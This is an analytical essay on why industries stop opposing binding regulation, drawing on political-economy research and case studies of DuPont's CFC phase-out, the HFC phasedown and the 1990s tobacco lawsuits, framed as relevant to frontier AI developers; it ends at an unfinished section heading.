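# When regulated industries stop opposing restraint, and whether AI developers will

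## What it means for an industry to stop opposing restraint

Businesses usually fight laws that would limit what they make or sell, but some later stop. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that thin the ozone layer, eventually backed a phase-out of their own product. Cigarette companies and carmakers came to accept, and sometimes request, rules they had resisted for years. Political scientists, economists and historians have studied such reversals, mostly in pollution control, health care and pensions. They disagree about what caused the reversals and how often anything changed beyond public statements. Both questions now apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because several of their leaders endorsed slower development in September 2026.

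Restraint here means a binding limit on what an industry may make, sell or develop, or on how fast it may do so. A duty to publish safety information is not restraint, and a firm can welcome such a duty while fighting every limit. A trigger is a change in a firm's circumstances that makes it stop opposing restraint.

### Interest, preference and position

*How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) distinguishes between a firm's interest, its preference and its position. A firm's interest is mostly profit, and it depends on what the firm owns and how it makes money, not on current politics. Its preference is its ranking of possible policies by how well they fit that interest. Its position is what it says in public, to a particular audience in a particular political climate.

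Duke Energy, an American electricity company, shows how far a company's public position can be from its interest and its preferences. In the late 2000s coal made up nearly 70 percent of its generation, so its interest was in burning coal without paying for the carbon. It presumably preferred no limit at all, then a national cap on emissions with free permits for existing polluters, and last a cap with auctioned permits or direct regulation by the Environmental Protection Agency. Publicly, it supported a cap. Jim Rogers, Duke's chief executive, had explained the reasoning in 2005, saying that when a parade forms in Washington, a company can get run over or "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". Duke joined the US Climate Action Partnership, a lobby whose draft became the model for the cap-and-trade bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2009.

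The outcomes that Duke thought possible had changed, though its power plants had not. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson 2002) illustrates the general problem by placing policies on a line from left to right. If every policy with a chance of passing sits at the end a firm dislikes, the firm will back the least bad of them, and an observer who looks only at the final choice will count the firm as a supporter.

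### Silence, acceptance, support and compliance

A firm that says nothing about a rule may oppose it or privately want it. Drahos's *Breaking ranks* uses 71 confidential interviews to trace how American oil and gas companies responded to federal limits on methane leaks between 2014 and 2021. When the Obama administration wrote the limits, the trade associations and more than thirty companies publicly opposed them or asked for weaker ones. The largest companies pointed to their associations' stance or kept quiet. A few companies told officials or others in the associations that they favored regulation, but none said so in public. An executive at one of them recalled, "We weren't going to take on API", meaning the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby. Drahos therefore treats a silent company as holding its trade association's position, but leaves open whether the company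 privately agrees with it. This seems right, since the association lobbies on its members' behalf whether or not each of them speaks.

A firm that accepts a rule stops lobbying and suing to prevent it, which goes further than staying silent, though the firm may have no enthusiasm for the rule. Korpi (2006), in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, calls such firms "consenters" and distinguishes them from protagonists, who want a reform from the start, and antagonists, who fight it. Korpi argues that rival historians of the welfare state found employers consenting late in the process and mistook them for protagonists.

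A company that supports restraint gives something up for it. Pacific Gas & Electric, a California utility with no coal plants, spent over $27 million in 2008 lobbying for climate legislation, and it left the US Chamber of Commerce because the Chamber opposed the legislation.

A firm can comply with a rule and still oppose it, for example by challenging it in court. Even years of quiet compliance don't prove that a firm has changed its mind. Hacker and Pierson point out that firms may have concluded that repeal is hopeless, or may have weakened the rule while officials were implementing it. Some firms do come to view the rule more favorably. An industry's position can also change without any single company changing its own, if the firms the rule hurt shrink or close while the firms it favored grow.

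That last possibility is a reason to use the term "the industry" carefully. In the methane case, the companies opposed the limits together under Obama. They split under the first Trump administration, when twelve companies, including ExxonMobil, BP and Shell, publicly defended federal regulation while nearly all the trade associations backed its repeal. In 2021, with a new president and a Congress ready to restore the limits, the American Petroleum Institute also endorsed federal regulation. *From Foe to Friend?* (Vormedal 2011) uses "tipping point" for the moment when a critical mass of leading industries begins to push for new rules. In most industries that have stopped opposing restraint, some firms did so years before others.

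### Strategic and sincere support

Vormedal and Meckling sort firms' positions by whether the firm would gain from a reform and whether the political climate favors it. The political climate combines the positions of lawmakers, other interest groups and the public. The scheme builds on a typology in Meckling's *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (2015).

| | Political climate against reform | Political climate for reform |
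|---|---|---|
| Firm would lose from reform | Opposition | Strategic support |
| Firm would gain from reform | Non-participation | Sincere support |

Strategic support means publicly backing a rule that runs against the firm's interests because opposing it would be politically damaging. Sincere support means backing a rule that serves the firm's interests. Non-participation means staying out of the debate over a rule that would benefit the firm because it sees little chance of winning. Drahos replaces non-participation with "strategic opposition", because some oil companies that privately wanted methane limits went along with the campaign against them, partly to keep their standing among their peers.

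The causal claim is that a change in politics moves a firm from the left column of the table to the right. The change may be a regulatory threat (a credible prospect of a harsher rule if the firm refuses a milder one), an activist campaign, or competitors changing sides. None of these affects what the firm earns from its products, so a firm that would lose from the reform moves only as far as strategic support.

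Policy and markets can move a firm from the top row to the bottom. Policy does so through feedback, in which a rule already in force changes firms' investments and therefore their interest in keeping the rule. Amendments to the US Clean Air Act in 1977 and 1990 treated existing coal plants far more leniently than new ones, and many owners of old plants came to want the law extended because it protected them from newcomers. Markets change firms' interests mainly through technology. Large English textile manufacturers came to favor the Factory Act of 1833, which restricted child labor, as they replaced water mills with steam-powered machinery. Their smaller competitors still used water power and relied more on child labor.

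Vormedal and Meckling expect sincere support to last longer than strategic support, because companies have no reason to continue strategic support once the pressure lifts. American Electric Power, for example, which relied on coal for 84 percent of its power, backed cap-and-trade in the late 2000s but opposed the Obama administration's limits on power-plant emissions a few years later. But even sincere support lasts only while the policy serves the company's interests. When ExxonMobil and other oil companies endorsed a carbon tax of $40 a ton, one reason was that they had moved into natural gas, and the tax would have driven customers from coal to gas. Vormedal and Meckling predict that this support will reverse once coal is gone and gas is the dirtiest fuel left.

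To tell the two apart, they estimate the firm's interest from its assets and compare it with the stated position, then check whether the firm says the same thing everywhere. Exelon, whose generation was over 90 percent nuclear, stood to gain from cap-and-trade the equivalent of 36 percent of its operating income, and it too left the Chamber of Commerce. Duke and the oil companies in the same coalition kept their ties to associations working against the bill. *The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman 2012) similarly recommends comparing what a firm says at different times and to different audiences. It adds that firms can also fake opposition, withholding support for a bill they like in order to extract concessions.

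The evidence is limited to one country and one issue, American climate policy from the 1990s to 2020, and Vormedal and Meckling say they do not know whether other industries follow the same sequence. The word "sincere" is also misleading, because it refers to profit and not to conviction. An executive who believes in a rule that will cost the company money fits neither kind of support, and an observer using this method would probably classify that executive as "strategic". Drahos loosens the definition a little by counting reputation as part of a company's interest. For example, some oil companies wanted methane limits on everyone because the worst leakers were hurting the reputation of all natural gas.

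### A decision rule

A small calculation makes the role of each trigger easier to see. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real firm. Suppose the government offers a moderate rule, and a firm that refuses it faces a chance p of getting a harsher one. The firm accepts the moderate rule when

profit under the moderate rule ≥ (1 − p) × profit with no rule + p × profit under the harsher rule − cost of opposing.

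If the firm earns 100 with no rule, 80 under the moderate rule and 40 under the harsher one, and opposition costs it 5 in lobbying, legal fees and bad publicity, the right-hand side is 95 − 60p. Both sides equal 80 at p = 0.25, so the firm fights when p is lower and accepts the moderate rule when p is higher. For example, the right-hand side is 89 at p = 0.1 and 65 at p = 0.5.

Economists have used conditions of this kind for some time. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), a firm signs a voluntary pollution agreement if the agreement would cost it no more than it expects to pay without one, given the chance of legislation. This condition leaves out the cost of opposing restraint.

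Researchers have proposed five explanations for why industries stop opposing restraint, and these work on different terms of the inequality:

- Firms give way when they have a substitute, another product they can sell profitably once the law limits the old one, as DuPont did with CFCs. This raises profit under the moderate rule; at 90 instead of 80, the firm accepts once p reaches about 0.08.
- Firms give way when liability exposure, the money and control they stand to lose in court for harm their product causes, makes the unregulated business worth less. If profit with no rule drops from 100 to 90, acceptance starts at p = 0.10.
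- Firms back a rule that burdens their competitors more than themselves (economists call this raising rivals' costs), or one national rule in place of many state ones. The extra market share raises profit under the moderate rule, while a patchwork of state laws lowers profit without a national one.
- Firms want outside rules after an accident or scandal has cost them the public's trust. Opposing becomes more expensive, and if its cost goes from 5 to 15 the firm accepts from about 0.08; lost customers may also cut the profit available with no rule.
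- Firms have changed only their tactics, because they now expect something worse if they refuse. All three profits stay where they were, and p has risen past 0.25.

A firm that would earn 80 under the moderate rule and 100 under no rule accepts the rule only strategically, and it will oppose the rule again if an election pushes p back down to 0.1. A market change, such as a substitute that raises the 80 to 90, shrinks the firm's loss but leaves its acceptance strategic. Acceptance becomes sincere when profit under the rule exceeds 100, because the firm then wants the rule even if nobody is threatening it.

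Some triggers can also fail. Lawsuits make the firm more willing to accept the moderate rule only if that rule, or a settlement that comes with it, gives some protection from them. If lawsuits cost the firm 15 whatever happens, all three profits fall by 15 and the firm still switches at p = 0.25. A substitute that helps only under the harsher rule makes the firm less willing to accept the moderate one. If it raises the firm's profit under the harsher rule from 40 to 70, p has to reach 0.5 before the firm accepts.

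Accepting a moderate rule can lead to a harsher one, a danger Drahos calls precipitation risk. Oil executives feared that any support for methane limits on new wells would bring limits on all the old ones, and one called the rule "the camel's nose under the tent". If acceptance brings a one-in-four chance of the harsher rule, the moderate rule is worth 70 on average instead of 80, and the firm keeps opposing it until p reaches about 0.42.

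In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm can also lower the chance p by cleaning up a little on its own before negotiations start. The regulator then has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into passing one. A firm near the switching point may find this cheaper than accepting the rule, which is a reason to be wary of treating voluntary measures as a step toward restraint.

Whether a company expects to profit from a rule also depends on how far ahead it looks, because a rule often costs money now and pays off, if at all, years later. In *Fighting the Future*, Finnegan and Meckling (2026) studied American companies in polluting industries from 2012 to 2020. Because they distrusted the companies' own statements, they measured opposition to climate policy by the share of each company's political donations that went to Republicans. Companies listed on the stock market opposed climate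 policy more than similar private ones, and companies with a large, concentrated owner opposed it less. Donations are a blunt measure, since firms give for many reasons, but membership of anti-climate coalitions and lobbying expenditure gave the same result. Two firms with the same prospects over twenty years may therefore take opposite positions if one has to answer to investors who will sell after a bad quarter.

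## DuPont and CFCs as a case for substitutes

DuPont, an American chemical company and the largest producer of CFCs, fought limits on them for twelve years. In 1986 it endorsed an international cap, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. By then it was developing replacement chemicals that it expected to sell for five to ten times the price. If firms stop opposing limits once they have something better to sell, DuPont should be the clearest example. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), who had help from DuPont officials, concluded in *There's Money in the Air* that the company saw a chance to turn a mature and barely profitable business into a lucrative one.

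### From the ozone theory to the phase-out

General Motors' laboratories developed CFCs in the 1920s. They were cheap, nontoxic and nonflammable, and manufacturers came to use them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

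In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer and damage crops.

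While it campaigned to delay regulation of CFCs, DuPont declared in a *New York Times* advertisement of June 30, 1975, that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. *Du Pont: A Case Study in the 3D Corporate Strategy*, a paper by campaigners hostile to the company, contrasts this with a trade-magazine report from the following month in which DuPont's chairman dismissed the theory of ozone depletion as "a science fiction tale". DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for research that it and other producers were funding with $3–5 million. It also warned that industries connected to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans.

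DuPont's customers began abandoning CFCs before the federal government restricted them. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols. The National Academy of Sciences upheld Molina and Rowland's conclusions in 1976, and the United States banned nonessential CFC spray cans in 1978, according to a Clinton White House history.

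This left American producers with more factory capacity than they could use. They couldn't raise the real price of CFCs for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers steep discounts. European producers such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments had rejected the American approach. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban.

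DuPont had meanwhile been looking for replacements, and spent some $70 million on the search in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It identified the most important one, HFC-134a, in 1976, patented a way of making it in 1980, and then stopped the search. New Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 cut the predicted ozone loss to 2–4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for extending the limits beyond aerosols. Customers would not pay more for a new chemical while the old one was available. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

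In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning every spring, far faster than anyone had predicted. Nobody knew yet whether CFCs were the cause, but a "hole" alarmed people in a way that a slow decline had not. World production of CFCs had also climbed back to its mid-1970s level. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, fed the expected growth into atmospheric models and got significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. DuPont's assessment was that production should stay at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

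In a position statement dated September 26, 1986, DuPont endorsed a United Nations protocol to limit CFC emissions worldwide. It said alternatives could be on sale in volume in roughly five years if customers and producers had "the necessary incentives". A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which called for a 50 percent cut in production by about the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty but resisted going further. On March 4, 1988, Heckert wrote to US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

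Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists working with NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production entirely.

### Why a phase-out could pay

The two most widely used compounds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, were commodities that sold on price. The replacements required sophisticated chemical engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont expected to face only a few large competitors. It planned to sell smaller quantities of several specialized chemicals at much higher prices and earn more revenue than before. Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, pointed out that the world bought $3 billion of CFCs and that regulation was about to eliminate 70 percent of that, which created "a tremendous market potential".

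Customers could bear a price five to ten times higher because the refrigerant was a small part of what a refrigerator or an air conditioner cost to make. If it were half a percent, to take a purely illustrative figure, a fivefold increase in its price would add 2 percent to the cost of the machine, and a tenfold increase 4.5 percent. Manufacturers worried more about equipment already in use, which they had to keep supplied with CFCs until it wore out. A gradual phase-out solved most of that problem.

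A cap could also raise profits before any substitute was ready, because CFCs would sell for more if the supply were limited. Maxwell and Briscoe mention that an outsider might have suspected DuPont of propping up the price of a weak product. They think the substitutes mattered more to the company, because customers would look for alternatives as soon as they doubted that CFCs would stay available.

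Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* makes the most ambitious version of the argument, that progress on substitutes, starting in the 1970s, made each political step easier. It notes that DuPont applied for more than twenty patents on CFC alternatives around the time of the Montreal Protocol. It also cites a poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. The poll is decent evidence that overwhelming public demand did not force the treaty through. It is weaker evidence that public pressure didn't matter to DuPont, which had seen in 1975 how quickly a minority of worried shoppers and a few big customers could destroy a market.

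DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part in the company's decision to give up CFCs, and the officials are probably right. The original patents on CFCs, a product from the 1920s, had expired long before 1986, so their expiry can't explain why DuPont changed its mind that year. Some critics prefer the simpler commercial explanation that producers gave up CFCs because the patents had run out. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, suggested as much in 1990.

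### Why the substitutes were not enough

DuPont knew about the main replacements for at least six years before it supported any limit. Its position changed when other circumstances did:

| Period | Substitute | Threat of American regulation | Rule covering foreign competitors | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | None ready for aerosols | High | None | Opposed limits |
| 1980 | Identified, too costly to sell | Real, soon fading | None | Opposed limits |
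| 1981–85 | Known, research halted | Low | None | Opposed limits |
| 1986–87 | About five years from market | High | Under negotiation | Backed a cap |
| March 1988 | In development | High | Signed | Announced a phase-out |

The middle rows are the strongest evidence against a theory based on technology alone. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits from aerosols to other uses and eventually banning CFCs. DuPont had just published its findings on alternatives, several of which it judged safe and suitable for some uses. It still helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of CFC producers and users, to fight the proposal. Once the threat of regulation had passed, DuPont stopped funding work on substitutes. Under the decision rule set out earlier, the substitutes were worth little to DuPont until a limit became likely, because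 they raised its profit only under a limit.

By 1986 further American regulation of CFCs was likely. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to follow up its 1980 proposal, and the settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether to regulate further. EPA officials were saying publicly that chlorine would stop accumulating in the atmosphere only if production fell by 85 percent at once. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. The Montreal Protocol, with its 50 percent cut spread over more than a decade, was the milder option. DuPont wanted twenty to thirty years for the transition, and the EPA wanted ten.

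The lawsuit's separate effect is hard to measure because the ozone hole was discovered at almost the same time. But the lawsuit did prevent the EPA from continuing to neglect the issue, as it had after 1980.

European competition explains why DuPont asked for a treaty. After the American ban of the 1970s, DuPont lost sales while its European rivals kept theirs, and a second American ban would have had the same effect. A rule that also bound the Europeans was therefore worth more to DuPont than the same rule at home. The EPA's 1980 proposal would not have bound them, which may be one more reason DuPont fought it. DuPont's support for the protocol depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would give the Europeans no advantage. The Europeans suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted the idea of a cap, but only at a level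 that left room for growth, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

So a substitute was not sufficient, but it is harder to tell whether one was necessary. DuPont's behavior in the 1970s suggests that it was, because the company faced a serious threat with no replacement ready for aerosols and resisted to the end. Governments, too, were unwilling to abolish refrigeration. President George H. W. Bush accepted a full phase-out in 1989 on the condition that safe substitutes were available. Political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted in Dialogue Earth, called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody would develop substitutes without regulation and few people thought regulation possible without the promise of substitutes.

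On the other hand, CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987. A company can give up a product that small without replacing it if keeping it causes enough trouble. Hoechst, the largest German producer, earned about 0.5 percent of its turnover from CFCs, and Falkner reports that its managers did not want more bad publicity over so small a business. In 1989 Hoechst set a 1995 deadline for leaving the market, five years before DuPont's.

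The claim that a substitute is necessary therefore holds best for the refrigeration industry as a whole, which could not have accepted a ban with nothing to put in its machines. It is less certain for a diversified chemical company. DuPont probably could have abandoned CFCs without a substitute, but it is hard to imagine the company lobbying other countries to do the same.

### DuPont's own account, and the scientists

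Glas (1988), in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, wrote that DuPont's view had evolved with the best available scientific information. Another DuPont official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the phase-out decision. Glas told the *New York Times* that his children had called the news fantastic and that it felt good to be doing something important. Abbotts (1990), in *Making of the Ozone Hole*, contrasts this remark with the industry's earlier conduct.

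The dates support this account for March 1988. Heckert was still defending moderate cuts in his letter of March 4, and the only large event between that letter and the March 24 announcement was the panel's report. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, and he and Steed recommended curtailing production as soon as the report came out.

The account explains 1986 less well. That September, DuPont said that it saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels and that an adequate scientific understanding was many years away. Its 1975 pledge required reputable evidence of harm, so by that standard the company should have carried on. Its stated reason for not doing so was precaution, which was a good reason, because the models consistently showed that rapid and sustained growth in CFC use would deplete ozone and nobody could say what rate of growth was safe. Production was below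 its 1974 peak in 1980, but much the same reasoning would have justified a cap then, and DuPont opposed one.

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) gives scientists a larger role, without simply accepting DuPont's account. After more than thirty-five interviews, Haas concluded that an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who shared an understanding of the problem, had shaped both American government policy and DuPont's. Its members gathered data, persuaded individuals and took up positions in decision-making bodies. McFarland, an atmospheric scientist whom DuPont hired in the early 1980s, fits this description well, since he later brought his colleagues' conclusions to the company's management.

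Falkner objects that the panel's findings did not dictate a particular policy. DuPont could have said that the Montreal cuts were a reasonable compromise while research continued, and most companies that used CFCs did say so after reading the same report. ICI's Mike Harris saw no major change of position in the phase-out announcement, because the end of CFCs had been clear for some time. Maxwell and Briscoe agree that the real decision came in 1986. They add that DuPont's head of external affairs wanted to announce first because other producers might otherwise take the credit.

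The scientific findings seem to explain the timing of DuPont's moves, especially the second, but they don't explain why DuPont acted differently from firms that had the same findings and no substitutes to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe also credit the company's habits. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chairman in 1974, thought that flat resistance to environmental laws was counterproductive. Under him, DuPont helped draft the Toxic Substances Control Act, and in 1980 it broke with the chemical industry's association to back a law making companies pay for cleaning up old waste sites. It still resisted rules on its own products during this time. These habits help explain why DuPont moved before ICI, which had similar long-term interests.

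### What DuPont got for its support

The market DuPont had hoped for turned out smaller and less secure. Congress taxed CFCs to capture some of the extra profit producers would make as supplies ran short. It enacted the tax in the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1989, though Maxwell and Briscoe place it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990.

The 1990 amendments did hurt DuPont in another way. It had planned to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, related compounds that still contain chlorine but do less damage to ozone. DuPont argued that even the possibility of limits on HCFCs would discourage investment in them. Congress limited them anyway and scheduled an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used. The treaty's members added their own HCFC phase-out in 1992, though American producers and air-conditioning firms won permission to keep using the chemicals in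 large buildings until 2030.

Electronics companies disappointed DuPont more, because they turned out not to need a replacement chemical. They had used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and at first they insisted that nothing else would work. Within a few years AT&T, Nortel and others had switched to other cleaning methods, some water-based, or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, CFC-113 had been the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

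Similarly, European aerosol makers chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs and harmless to ozone. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt refrigerator maker to try hydrocarbon cooling, and by 1996 the technology had 90 percent of the country's household market. The CFC producers kept most of the business in large commercial refrigeration, and in North America they also kept the household refrigerator market.

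Falkner concludes from this record that the industry never found a solution in which everybody won, and that economic interest alone cannot explain the treaty. CFC makers had fought regulation for more than ten years and then spent heavily on conversion. Maxwell and Briscoe, however, say that DuPont and the other large producers benefited substantially. The two accounts differ partly in what they compare the outcome with. DuPont may well have earned less than it would have if the ozone problem had never been discovered, but more than it would have under the strict American ban it feared in 1986. In Vormedal and Meckling's terms, earning less than if the problem had never been discovered would make DuPont's support strategic, even though the substitutes made that support much cheaper.

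DuPont's behavior after 1988 looks more like sincere support. The company spent over $30 million on alternatives in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In 1991 its executives encouraged the head of the EPA to speed up the phase-out, and the United States soon moved its deadline up from 2000 to the end of 1995. DuPont had new factories for the substitutes, so it had a reason to want CFCs gone quickly. The car industry had a reason to want CFCs to remain available, because 140 million vehicles still had air conditioners that ran on them. The government eventually asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for a year longer than the company had intended.

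### The second round

HFCs, the substitutes without chlorine, later became a target for regulation too. They don't deplete the ozone layer, but pound for pound they warm the atmosphere hundreds to thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide. Chemical companies developed newer refrigerants that cause far less warming, and their makers began to ask for limits on HFCs.

In 2015 the EPA prohibited certain HFCs in products such as new commercial refrigerators and car air conditioners. Two producers, Mexichem and Arkema (the successor to Atochem), challenged the rule, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not make companies replace HFCs they had already adopted. Honeywell and Chemours, the spinoff that had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business, had intervened to defend the rule. They took the case to the Supreme Court in 2018, although the EPA had by then suspended the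 prohibitions. Honeywell's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* said that the two companies and their suppliers had invested over $1 billion in safer alternatives, and complained that the ruling "perversely rewards the companies who did nothing". The Court declined to hear the case.

The split between these four producers is better evidence for the substitute explanation than anything in the CFC story. All of them sold refrigerants and faced the same climate science and the same regulator. The two that had invested in the new compounds wanted the rule, while the two that challenged it wanted to keep selling the old ones. Lerner (2018) reported that Chemours, besides making climate arguments, asked the EPA to help protect its new American investments from competition.

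The Alliance that DuPont had helped to found in 1980 took the same side. Under a new name, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, it supported amending the Montreal Protocol to promote refrigerants with less effect on the climate. Governments did this in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs worldwide. In 2018 the Alliance and the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI) published a study that predicted American ratification would create 33,000 manufacturing jobs. In 2020 manufacturers backed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which required a national phasedown. Their factories were spread across enough states to attract votes from both parties, and President Trump signed the act.

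Manufacturers then relied on the law when they invested. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigeration that runs on carbon dioxide, tripled its workforce at a factory in Georgia to prepare for the Biden administration's deadlines for new equipment. In 2025 the second Trump administration proposed delaying the deadlines. Hillphoenix objected at the public hearing, and Lennox, an air-conditioner maker, warned that customers would cancel orders and leave it with millions of dollars of unused materials. AHRI and the Alliance also opposed the delay.

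On May 21, 2026, the EPA gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six more years to stop buying new HFC equipment. "You're punishing those companies that did invest," John Hurst, the Alliance's director, said of the decision (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*). Hurst expected foreign manufacturers to use the extra years to sell their older models in the United States. *EPA Rollbacks Could Raise AC, Refrigeration Costs Despite Promise of Lower Prices*, from Inside Climate News, describes a second objection. The AIM Act still reduces the supply of HFCs in steps, so a delay in switching equipment raises demand for a chemical that is becoming scarce. A distributors' association estimated the extra cost at nearly $8 billion.

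AHRI and the Alliance sued the EPA in June. In August they asked the court for an expedited schedule that would allow arguments by December and a ruling as early as 2027 (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). Associations of contractors and distributors also sued. NRDC, whose lawsuit had helped put pressure on the CFC makers forty years earlier, announced that it was "joining industry to sue the EPA".

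The firms went to court to keep a limit that the government was offering to relax, so the threat of harsher regulation can't explain their position. DuPont had no occasion to defend a limit this way in 1986. But the firms' interest no longer came from the substitute alone. This was a fairly pure case of policy feedback, because the law had already led them to rebuild their production lines and they stood to lose that money if it weakened.

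Their support has limits. AHRI, the Alliance and Chemours had petitioned the EPA to reconsider parts of the Biden-era rule, and Solstice, which makes HFC alternatives, suggested a shorter delay for food retailers instead of none. The trade is also divided. Supermarket executives, who buy the equipment rather than make it, joined Trump at the White House to announce the rollback. McKenna (2026), in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, reported in November that Alta Refrigeration, a manufacturer in Georgia, is suing the EPA because it thinks the agency relaxed the rules too little. Trump has said he wants to get rid of the 2020 law itself so that a later administration cannot restore the old deadlines.

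## Tobacco as a case for liability

Cigarette companies offered to accept restrictions even though they had no better product to sell. On June 20, 1997, the four largest American manufacturers (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard) offered to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, give up most of their advertising, and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose authority they were contesting in court. Congress had won no comparable concessions from them since it first required health warnings on cigarette packs in 1965. The difference by 1997 was the number and kind of lawsuits they faced.

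The argument for courts over legislatures is that a lawsuit needs less support than a bill. An industry can lobby for decades to keep a bill from winning a majority, but a suit needs only a plaintiff, a plausible legal theory and a lawyer who will wait to be paid. The company then has to answer the suit and hand over its files. If the damages could exceed what the company is worth, it may offer concessions that a legislature has no power to impose. Advertising is the main example, because the First Amendment protects it but a company can waive the protection. The Senate Commerce Committee's *National Tobacco Policy and Youth Smoking Reduction Act* (1998), a report on the bill that followed the tobacco companies' offer, summarizes testimony on this point. Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, said the companies would give up constitutional rights, including some of their rights to advertise,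 only in exchange for limits on their liability. Richard Daynard, a law professor who had worked on the suits, told the committee that Congress could restrict the advertising without the companies' consent. Nobody had tested that in court, and the companies would certainly have sued.

### Why the suits of the 1990s were different

Smokers had been suing cigarette companies since the 1950s and had never collected anything. The companies refused to settle and would spend millions to win a single case. *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) compares this to an established business that fights every new competitor to deter others. Smokers also had to explain why they had ignored the warnings on the pack. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argues that the 1965 labels, which looked like a defeat for the industry, gave it an important defense in court.

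The states avoided this defense by suing for what they had spent treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The plaintiff was a state rather than a smoker, so the companies could not tell a jury that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke despite knowing the risks. A state could also claim far more than any one smoker could. Mississippi sued first, and the number of states suing eventually reached forty-one.

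Some legislatures helped the lawsuits. Florida passed a law in 1994 that let the state prove its losses with statistics instead of patient by patient, barred the companies from arguing that smokers had assumed the risk, and allowed courts to divide damages by market share. The law also applied to past conduct. The contrast between courts and legislatures is therefore less sharp than it looks. Florida's legislature could not have regulated cigarettes nationally, but it did rewrite the rules for suing their makers.

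Private lawyers found a similar way to pool claims. In March 1994, 65 law firms joined in *Castano*, a class action for smokers who said nobody had warned them that cigarettes were addictive. Each firm promised $100,000 a year. A federal appeals court rejected the class action as unwieldy in 1996, but by then the lawyers were ready to file separate class actions in the states.

The companies' own papers made all of these suits more dangerous to them. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, stole more than 4,000 pages from Brown & Williamson, and Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, put them on the internet on July 1, 1995. The papers indicated that the industry had concealed what it knew about smoking and health, which weakened the argument that smokers had made an informed choice. They helped a smoker win a jury verdict in Florida in August 1996, though a higher court later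 overturned it. Addiction was an especially sensitive subject. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a memo from the industry's trade association that called it "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have".

Then Liggett changed sides. It had less than 2 percent of the market and was close to bankruptcy, so it had little to lose. In March 1996 it settled with five states for $1 million each, spread over ten years, plus a share of its profits, though it was not making any at the time. In return for these terms, it conceded that smoking was dangerous and gave the states secret industry documents to use against its competitors.

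### Why companies that kept winning offered to settle

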